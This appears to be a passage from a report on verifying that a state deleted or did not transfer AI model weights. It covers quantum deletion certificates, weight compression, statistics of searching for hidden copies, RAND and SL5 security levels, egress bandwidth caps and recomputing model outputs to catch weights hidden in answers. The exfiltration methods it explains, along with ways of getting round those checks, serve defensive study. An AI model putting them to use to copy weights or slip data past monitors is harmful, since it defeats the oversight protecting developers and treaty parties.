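The impossibility argument begins with a copy that leaves no trace on the original. Quantum mechanics rules out such copies for some kinds of data. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩, like an ordinary bit, or in a combination such as |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit. It would turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so the machine's effect on a sum is the sum of its effects on the parts, and it would turn |+⟩ into

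(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

Two real copies of |+⟩ would be

|+⟩|+⟩ = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2,

which is a different state. No machine can therefore copy qubits of both kinds. Reading them carries a risk too. Someone who checks whether |+⟩ is 0 or 1 gets a random answer and destroys the original state.

Coiteux-Roy and Wolf build a deletion certificate from these facts. A customer wants to store a message on a server and later verify that the server has deleted it. The customer encodes the message in qubits in the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ and inserts "trap" qubits at random positions, each in the state |+⟩ or |−⟩. Only the customer knows the position and state of each trap. For a terabyte with 100 traps, this secret is about 4,000 bits long.

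To delete the message, the server measures whether each qubit is |+⟩ or |−⟩ and reports the results. The measurement destroys the information in the message qubits, which give random results, while the traps give the results on the customer's list. If the server had read the message first, it would also have disturbed the traps, and each disturbed trap would give the right result only half the time. A server that had read every qubit would pass with probability 2^(−100), or less than one in 10^30.

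The protection is partial, because a server that reads a single bit will probably miss every trap. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf also prove their bound only for attacks that measure qubits individually. Broadbent and Islam (2020), in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion*, obtain a stronger guarantee by also encrypting the message. Once the recipient has returned a valid certificate, it can't recover the message even if it later learns the key.

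Neither scheme suits the running example. In both, the party that wants the deletion prepares the qubits and keeps the secret, and the other party never has the data in any other form. The state trained its model itself, so the weights already exist as ordinary numbers on its cluster and in its backups. Encoding them in qubits would not delete those copies. The rival could prepare the qubits only if the state first handed over the weights.

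Starting with qubits wouldn't solve the problem, because AI chips compute with ordinary numbers. To run the model, the state would have to read the weights out of the qubits, which would spoil the traps and give it a classical copy that it could duplicate. It could then no longer produce a valid certificate, even if it wanted to delete everything. A certificate is therefore possible only for a stored copy that nobody has ever run. For the one-terabyte model, that copy would consist of eight trillion qubits, which its holder would have to keep intact until deletion.

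## Measurements of size, compression and concealment

No exchange of messages can reveal the drive in the official's safe, so the rival would have to physically search for it. How hard the search is depends on how small the drive can be, which depends on the size of the model.

### From parameters to bytes

The size of a weights file follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

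Many developers store each parameter in 16 bits. At that precision, Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, should take up 810 gigabytes. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 811.71 gigabytes. The one-terabyte model in the running example could have 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a trillion at 8 bits or two trillion at 4.

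The largest open models of 2026 use about four bits per parameter. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that the published files of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, total 1.56 terabytes. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) gives the sizes of two models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of an August update. The last column of the table is file size divided by parameter count.

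| Model | Parameters | Published files | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 | 284 billion | 160 GB | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 4.2 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |

At exactly four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take 1.4 terabytes. Its number format adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits. Moonshot presumably also stores some parts of the model more precisely. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses four bits for its "experts" (blocks of weights, only a few of which are used for any one word) and eight for everything else.

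These small files are the models as their developers intended them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes training that accounted for four-bit weights from the first round of fine-tuning onwards, so the model learned to work at that precision. A cheat who keeps the four-bit file therefore loses none of the model's intended performance.

Developers of closed models seldom publish even the number of parameters. But Elon Musk told investors that Grok 5, then in training at his company xAI, would have six trillion, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. He gave no file size, but six trillion parameters would take 3 terabytes at four bits each and 12 terabytes at 16 bits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.6 terabytes, for a model like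 GPT-4.

A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger. If the training program stores each weight and its two running averages as 32-bit numbers, the checkpoint takes twelve bytes per parameter, or 33.6 terabytes for a model with as many parameters as Kimi K3.

### Memory cards and data-centre drives

A microSD card, used in phones and cameras, measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, according to the software vendor MiniTool. Android Central's *Lexar's 2TB Silver Plus made me excited about MicroSD cards again* reports that Lexar's latest range, on sale since the end of April 2026, goes up to 2 terabytes. Every model in the table fits on one 2-terabyte card. TechRadar's *The largest microSD cards you can buy right now* listed cards of that size from about $170.

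In June 2026 the industry's standards body showed specifications for 4- and 8-terabyte SD cards, and manufacturers said they would be available "shortly", according to TechSpot. TechRadar reports that the same body claims cards above 2 terabytes already ship to some industries, although shops don't sell them. The SD format allows up to 128 terabytes.

Data centres use much larger drives. Micron began shipping a 245-terabyte drive in spring 2026, according to Bollengier's *Micron 6600 ION 245TB is now shipping* (2026). StorageReview's *245TB KIOXIA LC9 SSD Sets New SSD Density Record* describes a Kioxia drive that holds slightly more in a standard 2.5-inch case, about 10 centimetres long and 7 wide. Either drive can hold 157 copies of Kimi K3 or seven of the 33.6-terabyte checkpoints.

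Large drives also let a cheating state hide a copy among other data. A single rack filled with the Micron drives holds 177 petabytes, according to heise online's *177 Petabytes per Rack*. A one-terabyte model would occupy less than a hundred-thousandth of that rack. If the state had encrypted the file, inspectors who read the drive would see only random-looking data, much like any other encrypted file. They would have to make the state explain or decrypt all such data on every drive.

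The time needed to make the copy depends on the device. At Kioxia's quoted write speed of 3 gigabytes a second, copying one terabyte takes less than six minutes. Many large microSD cards carry a V30 rating, which guarantees only 30 megabytes a second. At that rate the copy would take more than nine hours, although many cards are faster in practice. Someone using a card may therefore need long, undisturbed access to a machine that holds the weights.

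### Lossless compression

Lossless compression, the kind used in ZIP archives, makes a file smaller without discarding anything. The unpacked file is identical to the original and has the same hash.

Weights can be compressed because they are similar in magnitude. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and seven for the remaining digits. The signs and digits are close to random, so they barely compress. But Zhang and colleagues found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines, the three most frequent exponents account for more than 67% of the weights.

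A compressor can therefore give the common exponents short codes and the rare ones long codes. The average number of bits needed is the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of weights with exponent i. For these exponents H is about 2.6, compared with the eight bits that the format sets aside. Each weight then needs 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits instead of 16, which makes the file about 1.5 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues got close to this limit with a working program, which reduced Llama-3.1-405B from 811.71 to 551.22 gigabytes and left its outputs unchanged to the last bit.

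Formats with fewer bits leave less for compression to remove. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shrank language models with eight-bit weights by 9.8% to 14.8%. The largest saving was on DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters.

*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters in several number formats. Its results fit this pattern for the more careful low-bit formats that companies actually deploy, which lossless compression could make only 1.1 to 1.3 times smaller. If Kimi K3's format behaves similarly, its 1.56 terabytes would shrink to between 1.2 and 1.4 terabytes. The paper also reports ratios of six to ten, but these come from plain four-bit versions. In such versions a few very large weights probably set the scale, so most of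 the others round to the same handful of values. These files compress well because the rounding has already destroyed much of the information.

These limits assume that the compressor treats each weight separately. A program that exploited patterns among neighbouring weights could in principle do better.

### Compression with some loss

A cheat who accepts some damage to the model can compress it much further. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reduces LLaMA-2 70B from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 20 gigabytes, and the model can run from the compressed weights.

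Brown and colleagues reasoned that a thief could compress the weights so severely that the model barely works, get them out, and then repair the model with a short round of further training. They tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word.

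| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score (%) | Loss on web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| compressed and retrained | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| compressed and retrained | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| compressed and retrained | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| compressed and retrained | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| compressed and retrained | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
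| compressed and retrained | 1.52 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The best-known result is for the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues describe it as 16-fold compression with a 1.6% loss of accuracy, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, and the loss is 1.6 percentage points. The repair training used one billion tokens (fragments of words), or about 0.01% of what the developer had used to train the model. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed file.

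The exam score understates the damage, though. The rise in loss from 3.28 to 3.69 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about a third lower on average. The same retraining after milder compression left the loss at 3.33, so most of this harm comes from the compression rather than the retraining.

The larger model fared worse. At 1.52 bits it scored 48.5%, compared with 70.5% before compression, losing almost half of its advantage over guessing. But Brown and colleagues used only 50 million tokens of retraining to repair it, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model. The loss may be due more to this limited retraining than to the model's size, and a state could do far more retraining.

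Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would shrink it from 140 gigabytes to less than one. They base this estimate on the average error in the weights. They did not run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models, so nobody knows how well a model restored from such a file would perform. A small average error is weak evidence that it would perform well, because some weights matter much more than others. In their tests on a 70-million-parameter model, performance began to fall steeply at about half a bit per parameter.

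Brown and colleagues did not test any frontier models. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model for which they report exam scores. Larger models tended to have smaller errors in their compressed weights, which suggests that frontier models might compress well, but testing this would require retraining one and measuring its abilities.

### How much compression helps someone hide a copy

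Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has broken into a server from outside and cannot plug in a USB drive. A smaller file takes that attacker less time to send over the network and lowers the risk of discovery. The official in the running example has staff who can walk up to the machine, and the whole model already fits on a card the size of a fingernail, so he gains much less from shrinking it.

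If the one-terabyte model has 500 billion parameters at 16 bits, storing them at 1.15 bits would take 72 gigabytes. That would fit in the spare storage of an ordinary phone, and a card writing at 30 megabytes a second would need 40 minutes instead of nine hours. A model already stored at four bits would shrink by less, because Brown and colleagues calculate their compression ratios relative to 16 bits. Kimi K3 at 1.15 bits would still take about 400 gigabytes, a quarter of its published size.

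Compression would make the most difference for the largest models. Six trillion parameters at 16 bits each need six of today's 2-terabyte cards, but at 1.15 bits they would fit on one. It is unknown whether the restored model would work well, so a state that wanted to avoid that risk would hide six cards instead.

### What a clean search is worth

Inspectors who search the state's buildings are looking for a tiny device that emits nothing when switched off. If they find nothing, the rival should become less suspicious, and Bayes' theorem shows by how much. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

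Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the state kept a copy, and that a search would find an existing copy 20% of the time. Out of a thousand such states, a hundred would have kept a copy, and inspectors would catch twenty of them. The other eighty would pass the search, along with all nine hundred honest states. Since 80 of the 980 states that pass are cheating, a clean result lowers the rival's suspicion from 10% to about 8.2%.

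In general, if p is the suspicion before the search and d is the chance of finding a copy that exists, the suspicion after a clean search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Chance of finding an existing copy | Suspicion after a clean search, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

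A rival with good reason to distrust the state might well start with a suspicion of 50%. To reduce that to 1%, it would need a search that finds 99 out of 100 hidden copies.

The chance of finding a copy is the chance that the inspectors search the place where it is hidden, multiplied by the chance that they notice it there. A 20% chance could mean that they search a quarter of the plausible hiding places and notice 80% of what is in them. With perfect equipment they would still find only 25% of hidden copies, and a clean result would leave the suspicion at 7.7%. The inspectors could test how often they notice hidden items by having a colleague hide cards for them to find, but they have no similar test for whether the state put its copy in a building that isn't on their list.

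A second search of the same places therefore adds little. Inspectors who have no right to open an official's safe will miss a card kept there every time they search. If each search instead had an independent 20% chance of finding the card, eleven searches that found nothing would lower the suspicion from 10% to just under 1%.

Limiting where copies could be kept would help more. Before training begins, the parties could agree that the weights will exist only at a few sites, that nobody may bring portable storage into them, and that guards from both sides will search everyone who leaves. Inspectors would then need to search only those sites rather than the whole country.

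If the rival knows from intelligence where the state keeps its most sensitive files, its inspectors can start there, and a clean result is stronger evidence that no copy exists. A tip that a copy exists may help the search, but it also raises the rival's suspicion, so even a clean result can leave the rival more suspicious than it was before the tip. Suppose an intercepted message raises the probability the rival assigns to a hidden copy from 10% to 60%, and the search that follows has a 72% chance of finding the copy if there is one. A clean result lowers that probability only to about 30%, three times what it was before the message.

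Insiders may be the best source, because they can know about a copy that no search would find. If each of n people who know the secret has an independent chance q of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 2%, this is about 10% for five people and 64% for fifty. The small size of the weights also makes it harder for the rival to learn of a copy this way, since one loyal engineer with a memory card can make it alone. More people have to learn the secret later, when the state wants to use the model and needs people to run it.

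Even a weak search can deter a state that has not yet decided whether to cheat. With a 20% chance of discovery, a state that weighs only the average outcome will keep a copy unless the penalty for being caught is more than four times the benefit of getting away with it. With a 5% chance, the penalty has to be more than nineteen times the benefit.

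## Security assessments of stored weights

A hidden copy could be anywhere, so the rival would do better to know about every copy from the moment it is made than to search for one later. A continuous record of every copy is a chain of custody. Security guidance for AI companies already contains most of the components, but it is meant to stop outsiders from stealing weights, and theft by outsiders is only part of what the rival needs to know about.

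### What a chain of custody would consist of

The state would start with an inventory that gives each copy's hash, which identifies the file, along with the serial number of its drive, its site and the people responsible for it. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend a similar check to companies that download published models, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They advise using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer released, because testing a model shows how it behaves but not which file it is.

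Identical copies have the same hash, so inspectors can't tell from the hash alone whether they have seen two copies or the same copy twice. The state could solve this by encrypting each copy with a different key, which would give every encrypted file its own hash.

The state would keep copies at only a few sites. At each one, two authorised people would have to approve any access to the weights. Numbered seals would show whether anyone had opened a cabinet, and cameras would record who had been near it.

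A log would record every action on every copy. To prevent later editing, the logging program can chain the entries together. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function, the program computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

so that each value depends on all the entries before it. Suppose the state sends the rival the latest value every evening. If somebody alters an entry from March, every later value changes and no longer matches what the rival has on file. But the chain can't reveal an action that the program never recorded.

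At intervals, inspectors would count the copies and compare the total with the log:

expected copies = copies at the last count + copies made − copies destroyed.

If the state had 40 copies, made six and destroyed four, the inspectors should find 42. If they find 41, one is missing, and if they find 43, somebody made one without recording it. But if an engineer makes an unrecorded copy and takes it home, the inspectors will still find 42, because they can count only the copies that are still there.

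### Gaps in the record

If the camera over a container of plutonium fails for an hour, inspectors can measure the contents afterwards. If everything is still there, nobody removed any during that hour. If the camera over a drive holding model weights fails, inspectors can check the file's hash, but this only confirms that the file is intact. No later inspection can establish whether somebody copied it.

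The most data anyone could have copied during a gap is the copying speed multiplied by the length of the gap. In ten minutes, a fast drive that writes 3 gigabytes a second could store 1.8 terabytes, more than the whole one-terabyte model. A slow memory card that writes 30 megabytes a second could store 18 gigabytes, less than 2% of the model. The inspectors could use the lower figure only if they knew that nobody had a faster device. They would also have to add the gaps together, because 56 ten-minute gaps would be enough to copy the whole model onto slow cards.

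A complete record is harder to keep during training. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for ninety days creates 2,160 checkpoints and usually deletes most of them before it ends. The log has to cover each one, including those that existed for only a few hours.

### RAND's security levels

The standard way of grading weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024) of how AI companies could prevent theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously done so. The rest were security specialists from government and industry, and specialists in insider threats.

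RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from the interviews and published sources. These are methods that help an attacker reach the weights or get them out. They include password guessing, bribery, hidden devices, military takeover and finding an extra copy with weaker protection than the main one. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

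The experts also estimated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND defined one security level for each class. It generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack that the measure guards against. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Measures relevant to custody |
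| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people, sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware protection for logs, a ban on devices near the weights, hardware limits on output |
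| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, supervision of everyone with access |

RAND says that systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" the attackers they are meant to stop, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

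### The SL5 standard and current practice

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest security level into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and up to $1 billion. This first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

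Under the standard, any system that uses the weights directly sits in a "Weight Enclave". Each enclave occupies a single site, has no connection to outside networks and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Staff enter the surrounding zone through small rooms with two interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest of five clearances needs a constant escort. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and a tamper-evident log records continuous checks on the chips.

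These rules would leave some of the copies in the running example unprotected. The secure network has no outside connections, so the state could not serve users from it. Copies at the state's public-facing sites would need different rules. The company also decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection.

The Task Force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach it. Lower levels could be reached sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to twelve months to defend against 31 of the more feasible attacks.

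It is harder to say which level any developer has reached. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, but its acknowledgements say that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and contributing is not a claim that their companies meet it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the framework from weights to the know-how behind them, says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. This is a supposition about normal industry practice, not an audit result.

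An outside audit would be better evidence than a company's own assessment. RAND's framework calls for external reviews from SL2 upwards and for an elite outside team to attack the system at SL3. The SL5 standard, by contrast, lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify a site. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. NIST, the US standards institute, is writing guidance on securing AI systems, including model weights, but says organisations don't have to use it.

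### Why good security does not rule out theft

Even if an auditor confirms that the state in the running example meets SL4, the rival can't convert that level into a probability that nobody stole the weights. RAND's experts scored attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. They did not estimate how often a complete theft would succeed against a site at SL4, and the published scores are rough averages of opinion rather than measured rates.

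The scores also refer to a single operation, but a valuable model will attract many. If, for illustration, each of twenty independent attempts had a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

A clean incident record is weak evidence that weights have not been stolen when the likely thief is a state. RAND reports that most groups capable of sustained, sophisticated intrusions operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The formula for a clean search also applies here. If the rival believes there is a 20% chance that a foreign service stole the weights, and the owner would have noticed 30% of such thefts, a clean record lowers that probability only to about 15%.

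Tests can improve on these guesses. The SL5 standard calls for companies to run exfiltration tests, and RAND's SL4 requires repeated attempts by people and programs to get the weights out. The share of attempts that guards or alarms catch is a measured detection rate, but only for methods the testers know. RAND expects capable states to have other methods, and gives examples of states that used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

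An auditor can therefore give the rival good reason to think that theft by criminals or a lone employee is unlikely, but a major intelligence service could still steal the weights at any level of security that exists today.

### How an owner could comply and still pass on a copy

The controls prevent anyone from moving weights without the owner's permission, but an owner that wants to move them can give that permission. In the running example, an official could ask two cleared custodians to write the model to an encrypted drive. This is an ordinary procedure, because the SL5 standard requires physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's limited connection. The custodians would approve the transfer together, record it as a delivery to another enclave and hand the drive to a courier.

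A high security level is compatible with any number of authorised recipients. A state that has pledged not to transfer weights could break its pledge by placing a copy in an enclave in an ally's laboratory, and the copy would still be well protected if the building met the requirements and the security chief certified it. RAND's framework includes a category for models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, because many companies have legitimate reasons to supply models this way.

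Keeping a copy after pledging to delete the weights would be even easier. The state could leave one enclave off the list it gives the rival, and that enclave's security would keep out the rival's spies.

### What inspectors would need in addition

Inspectors would have to arrive before training begins. They would check that the cluster's storage was empty, register every drive and connection, and enter the first checkpoint in the inventory when the program saved it. For a model that already exists, the state has only its own records of the earlier period. It could make those records more credible by starting to send chained log values to a neutral party before any treaty is in force. Nobody could then rewrite the old entries unnoticed, but the rival would still have to trust that the log was complete when the state wrote it.

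From then on, the inspectors would need logs that the state doesn't control. They could install their own sensors on doors, network ports and cabinets, and compare the readings with the state's records. If their door sensor registers two people at midnight and the state's log shows nobody, they can investigate the discrepancy.

Thiergart and colleagues' security rules ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the zone that holds the weights, since any of them could leak secrets. The parties could instead put cameras outside the entrances and search everyone who leaves, which would require less trust than letting a rival film the racks. The inspectors would then know less about what happens inside, so the searches would have to be thorough enough to find a memory card.

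Inspectors would also need a list of everyone who has ever had access, and the right to question them in private. If the state had followed the advice to limit access to a few tens of people, inspectors could interview them all. But under the two-person rule, only two people need to know about a secret copy, and both may keep quiet.

The rule would be much stronger if the rival appointed one of the two people. The state could then make an unrecorded copy at a declared site only by deceiving or bribing that person. But it would have to allow a foreign official near its most valuable file, which the SL5 standard's vetting is meant to prevent.

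## Experiments on limiting and checking outgoing data

A rival can learn something about a data centre without stationing an inspector there, by measuring how much data leaves on its cables. Model weights take up much more data than most secrets, so a cap on outgoing data, called an egress limit, makes them slow to steal. Researchers have also tested ways to check whether the outgoing data consists only of the model's genuine outputs.

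### The arithmetic of an egress limit

If a site can send out at most B bytes a day, and a thief can compress the weights to S bytes, then getting a full copy out over the network takes at least

T = S / B

days. This holds even if the thief controls every computer inside, provided that the limit acts on the cable itself and not through software the thief could change.

The operator can't set the limit below what its users need. Suppose a site in the running example sends its users 1 terabyte of text a day, and the state sets the cap at that amount. A thief would then need at least a day to send out the one-terabyte model, and longer if any legitimate traffic continued. If the thief first compressed the weights 16-fold, the ratio that Brown and colleagues claimed for a small model, the resulting 62.5 gigabytes could be sent out in 90 minutes. To raise the minimum back to a day, the state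 would have to cut the cap to 62.5 gigabytes a day, a sixteenth of what the site's users receive.

The time may be even shorter. Traffic has peaks, and a thief who uses a cap set for the busiest hour all day can send out more than the average amount. An operator can prevent this by allowing short bursts but enforcing a fixed daily total. A thief who has broken into several sites can also take a different part of the weights from each, so B has to be the total across those sites. With five sites, the thief could take the uncompressed model in under five hours and the compressed one in 18 minutes.

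### From a proposal to a security standard

Ryan Greenblatt argued for these limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He argued that the text a company's best model produces over its lifetime is unlikely to be vastly larger than the model's weights. A developer that expected to generate far more text than it had used in training would usually do better to spend more on training a stronger model.

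Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 8 × 10^14 tokens in total. If the operator could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. In a small experiment, his colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

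Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that the idea would cheaply force thieves to attack the building physically, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. It works less well for small, cheap models, which generate far more text relative to their size.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 measures in its ASL-3 security standard, which is aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic expected the bandwidth limits to eventually be low enough to make removing the weights undetected very difficult. It did not claim they were that low yet, and it gave no figure for them in the announcement.

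Thiergart and colleagues intend the SL5 standard's hardware limit to hold even if every other defence fails. They also suggest sending less data out, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Similar hardware could help enforce a treaty on training, because a slow link between groups of chips makes it harder to train one model across them. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that work on those links and work on weight security can benefit each other.

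### Compressing the legitimate traffic

An operator that compresses its users' text before sending it can set a tighter cap. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how much this text could be compressed. They placed the same small language model on both sides of the cable and used its predictions to encode the large model's answers. A token to which the small model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015 bits. The receiver can reconstruct the text exactly.

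They also tried methods that preserve an answer's usefulness but not its exact words. The last column below gives their estimate of the minimum time to move a 1-terabyte model out of a site that produces 1 terabyte of text a day.

| Method | Text tested | Compressed size | Minimum time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 100% | 1 day |
| Predictions from a small model | Real chatbot conversations | 18% | 5 days |
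| The same, with adapters trained for each subject | Real chatbot conversations | 9% | 10 days |
| The large model shortens its own answer | Maths and coding problems | About 3% | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Maths, science and coding problems | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250 days, if it always worked |

In the most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten answers have to cross the cable, which takes ten bits instead of the roughly 18,000 in a typical answer to a hard maths problem. This corrected between 23% and 72% of the problems the small model got wrong on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. On most of the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement did not come from the large model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues say the method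 is not ready for use.

The exact methods are more practical, but a thief can compress too. If the operator compresses its text by a factor of c and the thief compresses the weights by a factor of k, the minimum time becomes

T = (size of weights ÷ daily text) × (c ÷ k).

With tenfold compression of the text and 16-fold compression of the weights, the one-day limit becomes 15 hours.

The starting figure of one day is also uncertain. The estimate of 1 terabyte of text a day for OpenAI is based on figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens a day. At two bytes per token that is 2 terabytes, but the calculation used 500 gigabytes. Correcting this would raise the estimate for OpenAI to 4 terabytes a day and cut the minimum time to six hours. A commenter used other public figures to suggest 1 to 10 terabytes of text per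 data centre per day and 1 to 10 terabytes of weights, and one of the researchers largely agreed. Those ranges give a minimum time without compression of 2.4 hours to ten days.

Egress limits protect small files much less. A thief could remove a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours from a site that sends out 1 gigabyte a day, and compressing the traffic tenfold would extend that only to a day.

### Recomputing a model's answers

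A cap on the volume of outgoing data does not show what the data contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to detect a compromised server that hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so another computer with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. This makes inference verification possible:

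1. A gateway outside the server logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks logged answers at random and recomputes which token the model should have chosen at each position.
3. It flags tokens that an honest server would be unlikely to have produced.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server already has the whole answer and can process every position at once. The server also doesn't need to check every message. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

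However, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt and seed even when no one has tampered with it. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with how busy the server is. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that small difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed and found that the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they compared. With a small model on their own hardware, the figure was 0.2%.

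The trusted server has to accept these legitimate differences, which leaves some room for hidden data. If it would accept k different tokens at a position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and about 16 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on how much data any method could hide, including methods not yet known.

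Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. At 1 terabyte of traffic a day, stealing 1 terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, this would fall to about 12.5 days. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much could escape if an attacker chose prompts for which more tokens are acceptable.

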